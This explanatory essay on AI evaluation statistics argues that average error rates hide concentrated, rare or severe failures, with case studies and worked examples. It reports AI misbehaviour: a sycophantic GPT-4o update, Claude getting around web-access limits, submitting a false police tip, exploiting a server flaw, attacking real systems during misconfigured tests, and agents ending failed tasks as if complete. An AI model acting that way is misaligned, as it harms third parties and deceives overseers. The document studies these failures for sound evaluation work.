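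*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends reporting stress scenarios and bounds instead of a tail measure when the data can't support a loss distribution. Evaluators can also count the failures above a fixed level of severity, which requires no assumption about the shape of the tail. In Wang's table, Gemma-3-4B and EuroLLM-9B have error rates of 38.7% and 34.4%, but errors of severity 3 or above make up 6.3% of Gemma's answers and 1.8% of EuroLLM's. This 3.5-fold gap is the largest at that level between any two models whose error rates are within five percentage points of each other, but it is well short of the "order of magnitude" Wang describes.

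The judges' severity scores are also too high. In a check of 100 answers, a human rater confirmed only about 22% of the scores of 3 or above, so the true rates of severe error are probably much lower. The gap between the two models could also be larger or smaller if the judges overrated one more than the other.

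## When does a good average mislead a decision to deploy?

An average error rate is enough to decide whether to deploy if each input is drawn independently from the same mix of inputs as the test, the system handles each input once, and every failure does the same amount of harm. It then doesn't matter whether failures are spread evenly across inputs or all occur on one subject.

Each use then fails with probability e, the average error rate. The number of failures in n uses therefore follows a binomial distribution with mean n·e and variance n·e(1 − e). Both depend on the failure probabilities p(x) only through their average.

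Under these conditions, a buyer has no reason to prefer System A, which has a 1% chance of failing on any prompt, to System B, which always fails on one subject that makes up 1% of prompts. Each produces about 100 failures in 10,000 uses, with a 95% chance that the number is between about 80 and 120. If a success is worth v and a failure costs c, deploying is profitable as long as the average error rate e is below v/(v + c). If a success is worth $1 and a failure costs $20, that threshold is 4.8%, and both systems earn about 79 cents per use.

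Some jobs come close to meeting the conditions. A museum that wants captions for a million old photographs can test a model on a random sample of them, then run it once on each of the rest. If a bad caption does about the same harm whatever the photograph shows, the average error rate is a sound basis for deciding whether to deploy the model.

### What happens when the conditions fail

The table shows how many failures to expect from 10,000 uses of each system.

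| How people use the system | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts from the tested mix | about 100 | about 100 |
| B's weak subject grows from 1% to 10% of traffic | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| One prompt, picked at random, used every time | about 100 | none (99% chance) or 10,000 (1% chance) |
| A second attempt after every failure | about 1 | about 100 |
| Someone finds a prompt that fails and everyone copies it | about 100 | 10,000 |

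In the second row, B's error rate rises from 1% to 10% although the model hasn't changed, and rerunning the original test would still give 1%. At the prices above, B now loses $1.10 per use. Usage could shift this way after a launch in Portugal or a partnership with a law firm. It can also shift the other way if people notice that B is bad at inheritance law and stop asking about it.

If no kind of input becomes more than R times as common in use as in the test, the error rate in use can't exceed R · e. In the table, R is 10, and B reaches this limit while A stays at e. A developer who knows only the average can't tell which of the two results to expect.

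Repetition leaves the expected number of failures at 100 but makes the actual number far less predictable. When one randomly chosen input is used n times,

variance of the number of failures = n·e(1 − e) + n(n − 1) · Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of the failure probability across inputs. The second term is zero for A. For B it dominates, and the standard deviation is 995 failures, compared with 10 for A. A company gets this effect when it builds one prompt into a product, or when it sets many copies of the same model to work on the same task.

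Retries and voting remove most of A's failures but none of B's. A developer who needs an error rate below 0.1% could therefore use A, despite its 1% error rate, and rerun it whenever a check catches a failure. With B, the error rate would stay at 1%, ten times the target.

People also look for weak spots on purpose. A shopper who tries random wordings on a shop's refund chatbot is as likely to find one that causes a failure with system A as with system B. With A the discovery is of little use, because the same wording will cause a failure again only 1% of the time, whereas with B it will do so every time and the shopper can post it online.

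Finally, harm can grow faster than the number of failures. A shop can absorb ten mistaken refunds in a day, but 10,000 might bankrupt it. Suppose harm equals the square of the number of failures. Expected harm is then the variance of that number plus the square of its mean, or about 10,100 units for either system after 10,000 independent prompts. If all 10,000 uses repeat one randomly chosen prompt, expected harm is still about 10,100 for A but a million for B.

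The cost of a failure may also depend on the subject. If a mistake about inheritance costs $2,000 and any other mistake costs $20, failures cost an average of about 40 cents per use with A and $20 with B.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version's sycophancy went beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

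The update's scores on fixed sets of questions, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing overall figures for thumbs up and thumbs down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

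The A/B test averaged users' approval, and none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The update had also introduced a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A model trained partly on users' approval can be expected to do well in a test that measures it.

Breaking the same approval figures down by topic probably wouldn't have helped. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations more favourably than average when those conversations could give them false beliefs or take over their decisions. OpenAI needed a measure of sycophancy more than it needed finer approval figures. Even a simple average rate might have revealed the problem, because staff could see within two days of the full release that something was wrong, which suggests that the change was widespread.

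The mix of topics in such a test still matters. In Anthropic's data on Claude, sycophancy is several times as common in conversations about relationships as in most others, so a test made up mainly of coding and factual questions could have understated the problem. OpenAI says one of its main lessons was that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier.

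The GPT‑4o update reached all of ChatGPT's users in two days, which left little time to learn from mistakes. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, that would have been 5,000 people, and an A/B test with 50,000 users would more likely than not have included none of those people.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B results look good.

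### Waymo and stopped school buses

People usually summarize a self-driving car's safety as crashes per mile, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, does well by that measure. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries.

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal in the United States when the bus is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

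A crash rate doesn't show how often Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses, because Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Even a rate of violations per mile would make the problem look small. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles, meets 100 stopped school buses and passes 20 of them. That is one violation every 50,000 miles, but one in every five encounters. We can't calculate either rate from the 25 violations in Austin and Atlanta without knowing the number of miles or encounters.

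A finer measure would probably have caught the problem. Stopped school buses are an obvious stratum to define in advance, since traffic law has a special rule for them. But the test would have needed to follow each encounter to the end. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, describes cars that slowed down or stopped and then passed the bus. A test that checked only whether the car stopped would have counted some of these failures as successes.

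Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct the software, and said it had finished updating them by 17 November of that year. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents isn't public, that Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and that opening an inquiry is not a finding of fault.

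The incidents after the update show that it didn't eliminate the problem, but they don't show whether it made violations rarer. The cars may have driven more miles after the update, and schools and the public had more reason to watch for violations once the story was known. The absence of citations is also weak evidence, because a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

None of this contradicts the crash record, because Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers overall and still handle one situation badly. Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, so finding out whether Waymo's cars are worse at this would require comparing how often each does it per encounter with a stopped bus.

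### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

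On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, saying that it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic told the police about the tip more than 11 weeks later.

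Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. An average over all of a model's work measures this habit poorly, because most tasks never put the model in that position. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety assessment of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports circumvention of restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. If the model met a restriction in one of every 1,000 outputs and worked around it 10% of the time, the average would be 0.01%.

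A separate and more serious group of incidents, for which Anthropic published the number of runs it had reviewed, shows more clearly how far such averages can mislead. During cybersecurity tests, four Claude models broke into real companies' systems or attacked other real targets. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The four incidents involved seven runs, and the rate depends heavily on which runs are counted in the total.

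| Runs counted | Runs in an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| 9.2 million of these that a first scan flagged for closer review | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts in an earlier search | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Simulated copies of a test with no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5 | not given | about 80% |

The last row counts severely harmful actions in a simulation that Anthropic built after the incidents, so it doesn't directly estimate what the model would do on the real internet. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions in about 30% of runs, always after stating that the environment was simulated. But in nine of 43 runs (21%) of a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations,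 according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no intended solution within its scope. Sorting the existing test results more finely wouldn't have exposed the problem, because an error rate can't be calculated for a stratum with no test cases. Anthropic has since added a cybersecurity exercise of this kind.

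A developer could run similar tests for the website cases by giving the model tasks that it can't complete without breaking a rule, on private copies of sites with sensitive forms, and reporting how often it stops. Random web pages are a poor substitute because few contain a form as sensitive as a police tip form, and a failure on a live form of that kind affects real people.

The low average may still be the relevant figure for many customers. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack a computer, and its products have safeguards that the tests lacked. A company that wants help with its correspondence can reasonably put little weight on the 80%, but a security firm that plans to run the model for hours without those safeguards should not rely much on the figure of one in 69 million.

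### The cost of waiting

Holding back a system that is better on average also does harm. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled this trade-off for self-driving cars. In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

The same argument applies to Systems A and B. Suppose people currently handle a million cases a month with an error rate of 2%. Each month of delay in replacing them with either system then means 10,000 avoidable failures. There is little argument against replacing them with A. B makes fewer errors than people only while its weak subject stays below 2% of the work, and even then, the error rate for clients with Portuguese estates rises from 2% to 100%. Someone who cares only about the total will accept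 that, but not someone who thinks a new system shouldn't make any group much worse off.

If the developer knows which subject B is weak in, nobody has to choose between these views. People can keep handling inheritance law while B does everything else, which lowers the overall error rate to 0.02%. Because B's failures are concentrated in one subject, giving people 1% of the work removes nearly all of them, whereas doing the same with A would remove hardly any. Waymo could similarly keep its cars away from schools while buses are running, which would give up far less of the safety benefit than taking the whole fleet off the road.

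The harm from delaying a deployment also depends on what users have in the meantime. If OpenAI had waited, users would have kept the previous version of GPT-4o for a few more weeks, and they got that version back anyway.

The decision is harder when nobody has found the weak subject yet. Suppose a month of testing would reveal B's weak subject. If the developer waits for the result, people make 20,000 errors that month. If it deploys B immediately and runs the same tests alongside, B makes 10,000. The two plans are identical from the second month on. Deploying immediately is therefore better if all errors are equally harmful, but waiting is better if B's errors are, on average, more than twice as harmful as people's.

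That is quite possible when all of B's errors fall on the same clients, or when nobody notices them for months. OpenAI began to correct GPT-4o within three days of its full release, but the false tip stayed in the Philadelphia police site's records for more than 11 weeks before anyone told the police about it.

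## Which statistics show what the mean conceals?

Several statistics distinguish System A, whose failures are spread evenly, from System B, whose failures all fall on one subject. Most of them need data that a standard test doesn't collect, such as repeated outputs for each prompt, a list of groups, or a grade for how bad each failure is.

| Statistic | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 1% | 1% |
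| 95th percentile of p(x) | 1% | 0% |
| 99.5th percentile of p(x) | 1% | 100% |
| Average over the worst 5% of single pass-or-fail outputs | 20% | 20% |
| Average p(x) over the worst 5% of prompts | 1% | 20% |
| Share of failures in the worst 1% of prompts | 1% | 100% |
| All 20 attempts at a prompt succeed | 82% | 99% |
| At least one of 20 attempts succeeds | practically 100% | 99% |
| Error rate in the worst subject | 1% | 100% |

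### Quantiles of the failure probability

The 95th percentile of p(x) is the failure probability that 95% of prompts don't exceed. It is easy to explain, but it ignores everything beyond the cutoff. System B's failures all lie in the 1% of prompts with the highest p(x), so its 95th percentile is zero and it looks better than System A.

Evaluators also never observe p(x) directly, only the share of failures in a limited number of tries. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this share reflects both real differences between tasks and luck. Every prompt on System A has a true failure rate of 1%, but if an evaluator tries each prompt ten times, about 9.6% of prompts will fail at least once, and the 95th percentile of the observed rates will be 10%.

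For a quantity that can be measured exactly on each prompt, such as money lost, there is a bound on quantiles that requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The chance that the largest of n independent values reaches at least the q-quantile is

1 − qⁿ (or more, if values can tie)

With 299 randomly drawn prompts, the largest loss is an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. A sample of 1,000 allows a tighter bound: the fifth-largest loss is an upper bound with about 97% confidence, because that is the chance that at least five of the 1,000 losses come from the top 1%. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 95% confidence takes 2,995 prompts. The method requires the prompts to be a random sample of real use, and it is useless for single pass-or-fail outputs, where the bound can only be 0 or 1.

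### When conditional value at risk only repeats the mean

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the losses in the worst fraction α of cases, so unlike a quantile it reflects the size of the losses beyond the cutoff. If the cutoff falls within a group of equal values, CVaR includes only enough of that group to make up the fraction. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 4% of runs score 0, 8% score 0.5 and the rest score 1. The worst 10% then consists of all the zeros and three quarters of the runs that scored 0.5, and its average score is 0.3.

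CVaR adds nothing to the mean when the outcomes are pass or fail and failures are rare. At an error rate of 1%, the worst 5% of outputs contains every failure and four times as many successes, so its failure rate is 20% for both systems. In general, for an error rate e no larger than α,

CVaR of pass-or-fail outputs = e / α

This is the average error rate multiplied by a constant, so it ranks models exactly as the average does.

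CVaR computed on p(x), the failure probability for each prompt, distinguishes the two systems. System A fails 1% of the time on its worst 5% of prompts, as it does on all the others. System B's worst 5% consists of the 1% of prompts on which it always fails and another 4% on which it never does, so its average failure rate on them is 20%.

Grading failures by severity can also help, but only if α is small enough. Bourigault and colleagues prove that when fewer than a fraction α of runs fall short of the best possible score, CVaR depends only on the mean, however the imperfect scores are spread. For example, two systems might each fail 1% of the time, with failures costing an average of $1 per use. Every failure of the first system costs $100, while 90% of the second system's failures cost $10 and the other 10% cost $910. Over the worst 5% of uses, the average cost is $20 for both systems.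 Over the worst 0.5%, it is $100 for the first and $190 for the second, and over the worst 0.1%, it is $100 for the first and $910 for the second.

Bourigault and colleagues compared two ways of planning tests to estimate CVaR, one aimed at the tail and the other partly at the mean. On workflows that answered exam questions and were heavily penalized for confident mistakes, aiming at the tail was clearly more accurate in 23 of 24 settings. On workflows that reviewed answers about financial reports, it was clearly less accurate in 15 of 16 settings and clearly more accurate in none. The typical question in those workflows had too few errors for the tail and the mean to differ.

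Luck inflates the CVaR of p(x), as it does the quantiles. With ten tries per prompt, the worst 5% of System A's prompts would appear to fail about 11% of the time, and with 100 tries, still about 3.4%. An evaluator can avoid this by using half the tries to pick the worst prompts and the other half to measure their failure rate. This gives 1% on average for System A and 20% for System B. For systems between the two, the result will be somewhat too low, because the first half of the tries won't identify the worst prompts perfectly.

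### The share of failures in the worst inputs

Concentration can be measured directly as the share of all failures that come from the worst fraction α of prompts. It follows from the CVaR of p(x):

share of failures in the worst α = α × CVaR of p(x) ÷ average error rate

The worst 5% of prompts account for 5% of System A's failures (0.05 × 0.01 ÷ 0.01) and 100% of System B's (0.05 × 0.20 ÷ 0.01). The higher this share, the more a developer can gain by fixing or blocking a few kinds of prompt.

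However, the share of failures in the worst 1% of prompts is meaningless when each prompt has only one output. If a test of 1,000 prompts finds ten failures, all ten will be in the "worst 1%", whichever system produced them. Even with ten tries per prompt, the worst 1% of System A's prompts would appear to account for about 14% of its failures.

A high share also isn't bad in itself, because it doesn't measure how many failures there are. The total can fall while the remaining failures become more concentrated, as with Whisper's invented text.

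### Success on every attempt

Agents often perform the same kind of task again and again, so evaluators increasingly report two statistics based on repeated attempts. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If a task has c successes in N attempts, unbiased estimates are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(N, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

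where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The evaluator calculates these for each task and then averages over tasks.

Reversing that order gives a wrong answer. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) takes an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on one flight-booking task and calculates that it will succeed three times in a row 34.3% of the time. This is right for a single task, but if 70% is an average over many tasks, and the agent always completes 70% of them and never completes the rest, its chance of succeeding three times in a row on a randomly chosen task is 70%.

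The difference is large in real data. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and a program checked whether the right records, and only those, had changed. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks never passed |
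|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra is much closer to System B. Astra either always passed or never passed three quarters of the tasks, compared with a fifth for Kimi. Astra passed 20 times in a row on 46% of tasks, while raising its average to the 20th power gives an expected rate of about 0.002%.

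The ranking therefore depends on the statistic. Astra is fifth by average success and second by tasks always passed. Kimi is sixth by average success and first by tasks passed at least once. Kimi passed at least 116 of the 147 tasks that Astra never passed, so most of those tasks aren't simply broken.

Kimi's high pass@20 is useful only if somebody can tell which attempt worked. Li and colleagues analyzed 12 of the models and found that in 81% of failed attempts, the agent changed some record and then ended as if the task were complete. A customer would then have little reason to ask again, and a second attempt would start from the altered records. Pass^k is therefore a better guide than pass@k for unattended work.

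A model with a 3% chance of failing a task on each attempt will still pass all 20 attempts 54% of the time, so a perfect record doesn't prove that the model is reliable on that task. The published pass^20 scores are also higher than the counts in the table would give, because Li and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with one failure in 20 attempts then scores 36% instead of zero, and Kimi's overall score is 17.6% instead of 13.4%. Not all of the inconsistency came from the models, since the simulated customer's wording varied between attempts and technical faults counted as failures.

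The gap between the two statistics also appears in coding. On the *SWE Atlas* (2026) benchmark, scores fall by a factor of two to three when agents must complete a task in all three attempts instead of at least one.

Repeated attempts at each task can also show how training improved a model. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on business tasks of this kind. The average success rate rose in all five business areas, but the share of tasks passed at least once in 20 attempts barely changed, so the training had mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already do. In banking support, the average rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, which doesn't show that the success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those declines were probably due to chance.

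### Error in the worst group

Worst-group error is the highest error rate among a set of groups, such as languages, topics or types of customer. Calculating it requires only one output per prompt, and it is the natural statistic for anyone who thinks a system shouldn't fail one group badly to serve the rest.

Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 has the lowest average error rate, 33.5%, but fails half of the hotel and travel booking tasks. GPT-5.6-sol has a higher average, 38.1%, but its highest error rate in any area is 42.5%, in consulting support. A company that needs acceptable performance in every area might therefore prefer GPT-5.6-sol.

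The evidence for that preference is weak. Each area has only about 100 tasks, so the two worst-area figures have standard errors of 4.4 and 4.0 percentage points. The 7.6-point difference between them has a standard error of about 6 points and could easily be due to chance.

Picking the worst group also biases its measured error rate upwards, because the group that looks worst has often been unlucky. If five groups all had a true error rate of 40%, measured with a standard error of 4 points, the worst would measure about 44.7% on average. With 50 such groups, it would measure about 49%. Retesting the apparent worst group on new cases removes this bias. Without retesting, differences between models on the worst of many small groups mostly reflect luck.

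Very small groups need different error bars as well. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that tests with fewer than a few hundred cases should not use the usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem. If a group has 20 cases and no failures, that formula gives a standard error of zero for the measured error rate of 0%. An exact calculation shows that the true rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

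The worst-group error also depends on how the prompts are grouped. If a developer reports System B's results for "law" instead of Portuguese inheritance law, and law makes up 10% of prompts, the worst-group error is only 10%. If law is included in a "social sciences" group with 30% of prompts, it falls to 3.3%. A critic can make a system look worse by using many small groups. If the critic divides 5,000 results from System A into 100 groups of 50, there is about a 75% chance that at least one group will show an error rate of 6% or more, although the true rate is 1% in every group.

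Evaluators can limit both tricks by naming the groups before seeing any results and publishing the figures for every group. This still misses faults in groups nobody thought of, so it helps to add a measure based on individual prompts.

### Weighting failures by severity

A severity-weighted error rate multiplies how often failures occur by how bad they are on average. Rabanser and colleagues use this for agents that break rules, such as exposing personal data. With their weights, which run from 0.25 to 1, the risk is

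risk = P(violation) × average weight of a violation

An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks has a risk of 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. An agent with severe violations in 1% of tasks has the same risk, 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Because the weighted rate is still an average and can hide such differences, Rabanser and colleagues also report the frequency and severity of violations separately.

The result depends heavily on the weights. These weights treat a severe violation as four times as bad as a minor one. If it were 100 times as bad, the second agent would be 25 times as risky as the first. Whoever chooses the ratio has to defend it, and reporting the number of failures at each severity level lets readers apply their own weights.

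### Do tail statistics change the ranking of models?

In an early paper, *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) compared models by CVaR (which they call tail value at risk) at every cutoff instead of one. If one model does at least as well as another at every cutoff, which economists call second-order stochastic dominance, anyone averse to risk should prefer it. In practice, each model often does better at some cutoffs and worse at others, so Nitsure and colleagues ranked models by how far each fell short of the others.

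In a test of how well 12 models followed instructions, Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats the others, but close to last on the rankings that accounted for the tail. Mean win rate doesn't measure how badly a model loses, so a model can score well even if it wins narrowly most of the time and fails badly on the rest.

However, this result is better evidence against win rates than against means, because it isn't a comparison with an ordinary average score, which, unlike a win rate, reflects the size of each failure. Flan-T5 also came close to last on a ranking that compared all the quantiles without emphasising the tail. When Nitsure and colleagues ranked five models by the toxicity of their output, the quantile and tail rankings mostly agreed. The models are also old now.

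In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 11 models 901 socially sensitive prompts, and three language models judged each reply for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. They combined the judgements into a harm score H between 0 and 1, then converted it to −log(1 − H), which spreads out the scores near 1. They compared an ordinary mean with their main statistic, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average converted score over the worst 5% of prompts.

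| Model | Mean score | CVaR, worst 5% | Share of total from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.74 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 19% |

*SHARP* states that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but its main results don't contain such a pair. Ranking the 11 models by average risk and by CVaR gives the same order, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places, and their CVaRs differ by only 8%. The worst 5% contains just 45 prompts. Abhishek and colleagues could clearly separate only 80% of pairs of models by CVaR, and most of the doubtful pairs were neighbours in the ranking. They recommend grouping models into risk tiers instead of ranking them strictly.

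The last column, calculated from the other two using the concentration formula, is more informative than the ranking. It shows that the safest model on average also has the most concentrated harm. The worst 5% of prompts supply more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total score but only a fifth of Llama's.

These scores have other weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the three judges, and a model can lower its score by refusing to answer. Each prompt got only one reply, so a prompt in the worst 5% may be there because of one unlucky reply. The choice of scale also matters, because on the original scale from 0 to 1, the CVaRs of the ten models other than Claude Sonnet 4.5 all fall between 0.96 and 1.

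So far, scoring repeated attempts at the same task has changed rankings most clearly, while averaging the worst scores from a single attempt has changed them little.

### Why related questions make an average look too certain

Concentrated failures also affect the error bar around the mean. The usual formula treats questions as independent, but many tests include several questions about one passage or one question translated into several languages. If the model misreads a passage, it may get every question about it wrong.

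Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this:

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the usual standard error, n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. If scores within a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the error bar widens, but if the scores are unrelated, the sum is close to zero.

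DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the clustering of questions by passage raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was only as informative as about 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth.

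A large increase is a sign that failures are concentrated. Suppose a test has ten questions on each of 100 randomly chosen subjects, and System B fails only the ten questions on one subject. Its error rate is 1%, with a usual standard error of 0.3 points and a clustered standard error of 1.0 points. For System A, both standard errors would be about 0.3 points.

Repeated attempts at a task also form a cluster. In the study by Li and colleagues, each model made 10,140 attempts. If these were independent, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 would both have a standard error of 0.49 points. The reported standard errors, which allow for differences between tasks, are 2.03 points for Astra and 1.55 for Kimi. Astra's is larger because its results vary more from task to task.

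Clustering works only if the evaluator knows which questions belong together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for language model tests, can use those groupings to calculate these error bars.

### What one tail number leaves out

Systems that fail in different ways can also share a tail statistic. Suppose System C has a 20% chance of failing on 5% of prompts and never fails on the rest. Its average error rate is 1%, and its average p(x) over the worst 5% of prompts is 20%, both the same as System B's. But C fails twice in a row only 0.2% of the time, compared with 1% for B, so a retry removes most of C's failures and none of B's. Their averages over the worst 1% of prompts also differ, at 20% for C and 100% for B.

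Reporting several cutoffs, or a curve of p(x) with the prompts sorted from worst to best, would distinguish B from C. It still wouldn't show what the bad prompts have in common or how much harm they do.

Tail estimates are noisier than means because they rest on fewer cases. Zhou's rules for deciding whether two models were practically equal allowed twice as much difference in the average of the worst 10% of scores as in the mean. Trying many cutoffs and reporting the most striking one makes the problem worse, so it is best to choose both the cutoff and the groups before seeing the results.

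## How should test cases be sampled to measure rare failures?

An evaluator can estimate rare failures more precisely by giving cases that are likely to fail a larger share of the tests than they have in actual use, then correcting the result for the uneven sampling. This can make the same number of tests several times as informative, and occasionally over a hundred times, but only if the evaluator has some idea of which cases are likely to fail.

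### What random testing costs

If a system fails with probability p on a randomly drawn prompt, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A thousand tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 0.3%, but can't distinguish 0.2% from zero. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) ran into this problem in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, with a model they had trained to compare secret codes securely. In 2,000 runs, neither the trained model nor the original typically failed, so they couldn't tell whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to find that it had.

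The bound is much weaker for any one part of the system's use. A subject with 1% of traffic gets about 10 of 1,000 random tests. If all 10 succeed, the failure rate on that subject could still be as high as 26%.

Measuring a failure rate takes more tests than putting a limit on it. To get a standard error equal to a fraction r of the failure rate p, an evaluator needs about 1/(p·r²) tests. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes 10 million tests. Those tests would produce only about 100 failures, and nearly all of the money would go to prompts that the system handles correctly.

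### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the evaluator decides in advance how many tests each stratum gets instead of leaving it to chance. The estimated overall rate is then

Σ W_h · p̂_h, with variance Σ W_h² · S_h² / n_h

For each stratum h, W_h is its share of real use, p̂_h its measured failure rate and n_h its number of tests. S_h is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result, √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the true failure rate. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the division of n tests that makes this variance smallest in 1934:

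n_h = n · W_h · S_h / Σ W_g · S_g

A stratum gets more tests if it makes up more of the system's use or if its results are harder to predict. Results are hardest to predict at a failure rate of 50%. A stratum that always fails needs hardly any tests, because every result is the same.

Suppose one stratum has 99% of traffic and fails 0.1% of the time, and another has 1% of traffic and fails 50% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.6%. W·S is 0.0313 for the large stratum and 0.005 for the small one, so the small one should get 0.005 ÷ 0.0363, or about 14% of the tests. With this split, the variance of the overall estimate is about 4.5 times lower than with random testing, so 1,000 tests give as precise an estimate as about 4,500 random ones. The table shows standard errors, in percentage points, for different ways of dividing 1,000 tests.

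| Plan | Tests in small stratum | Error, overall rate | Error, small stratum | Error, large stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 10 | 0.24 | about 16 | 0.10 |
| Proportional to traffic | 10 | 0.19 | 16 | 0.10 |
| Neyman | 138 | 0.11 | 4.3 | 0.11 |
| Equal | 500 | 0.14 | 2.2 | 0.14 |

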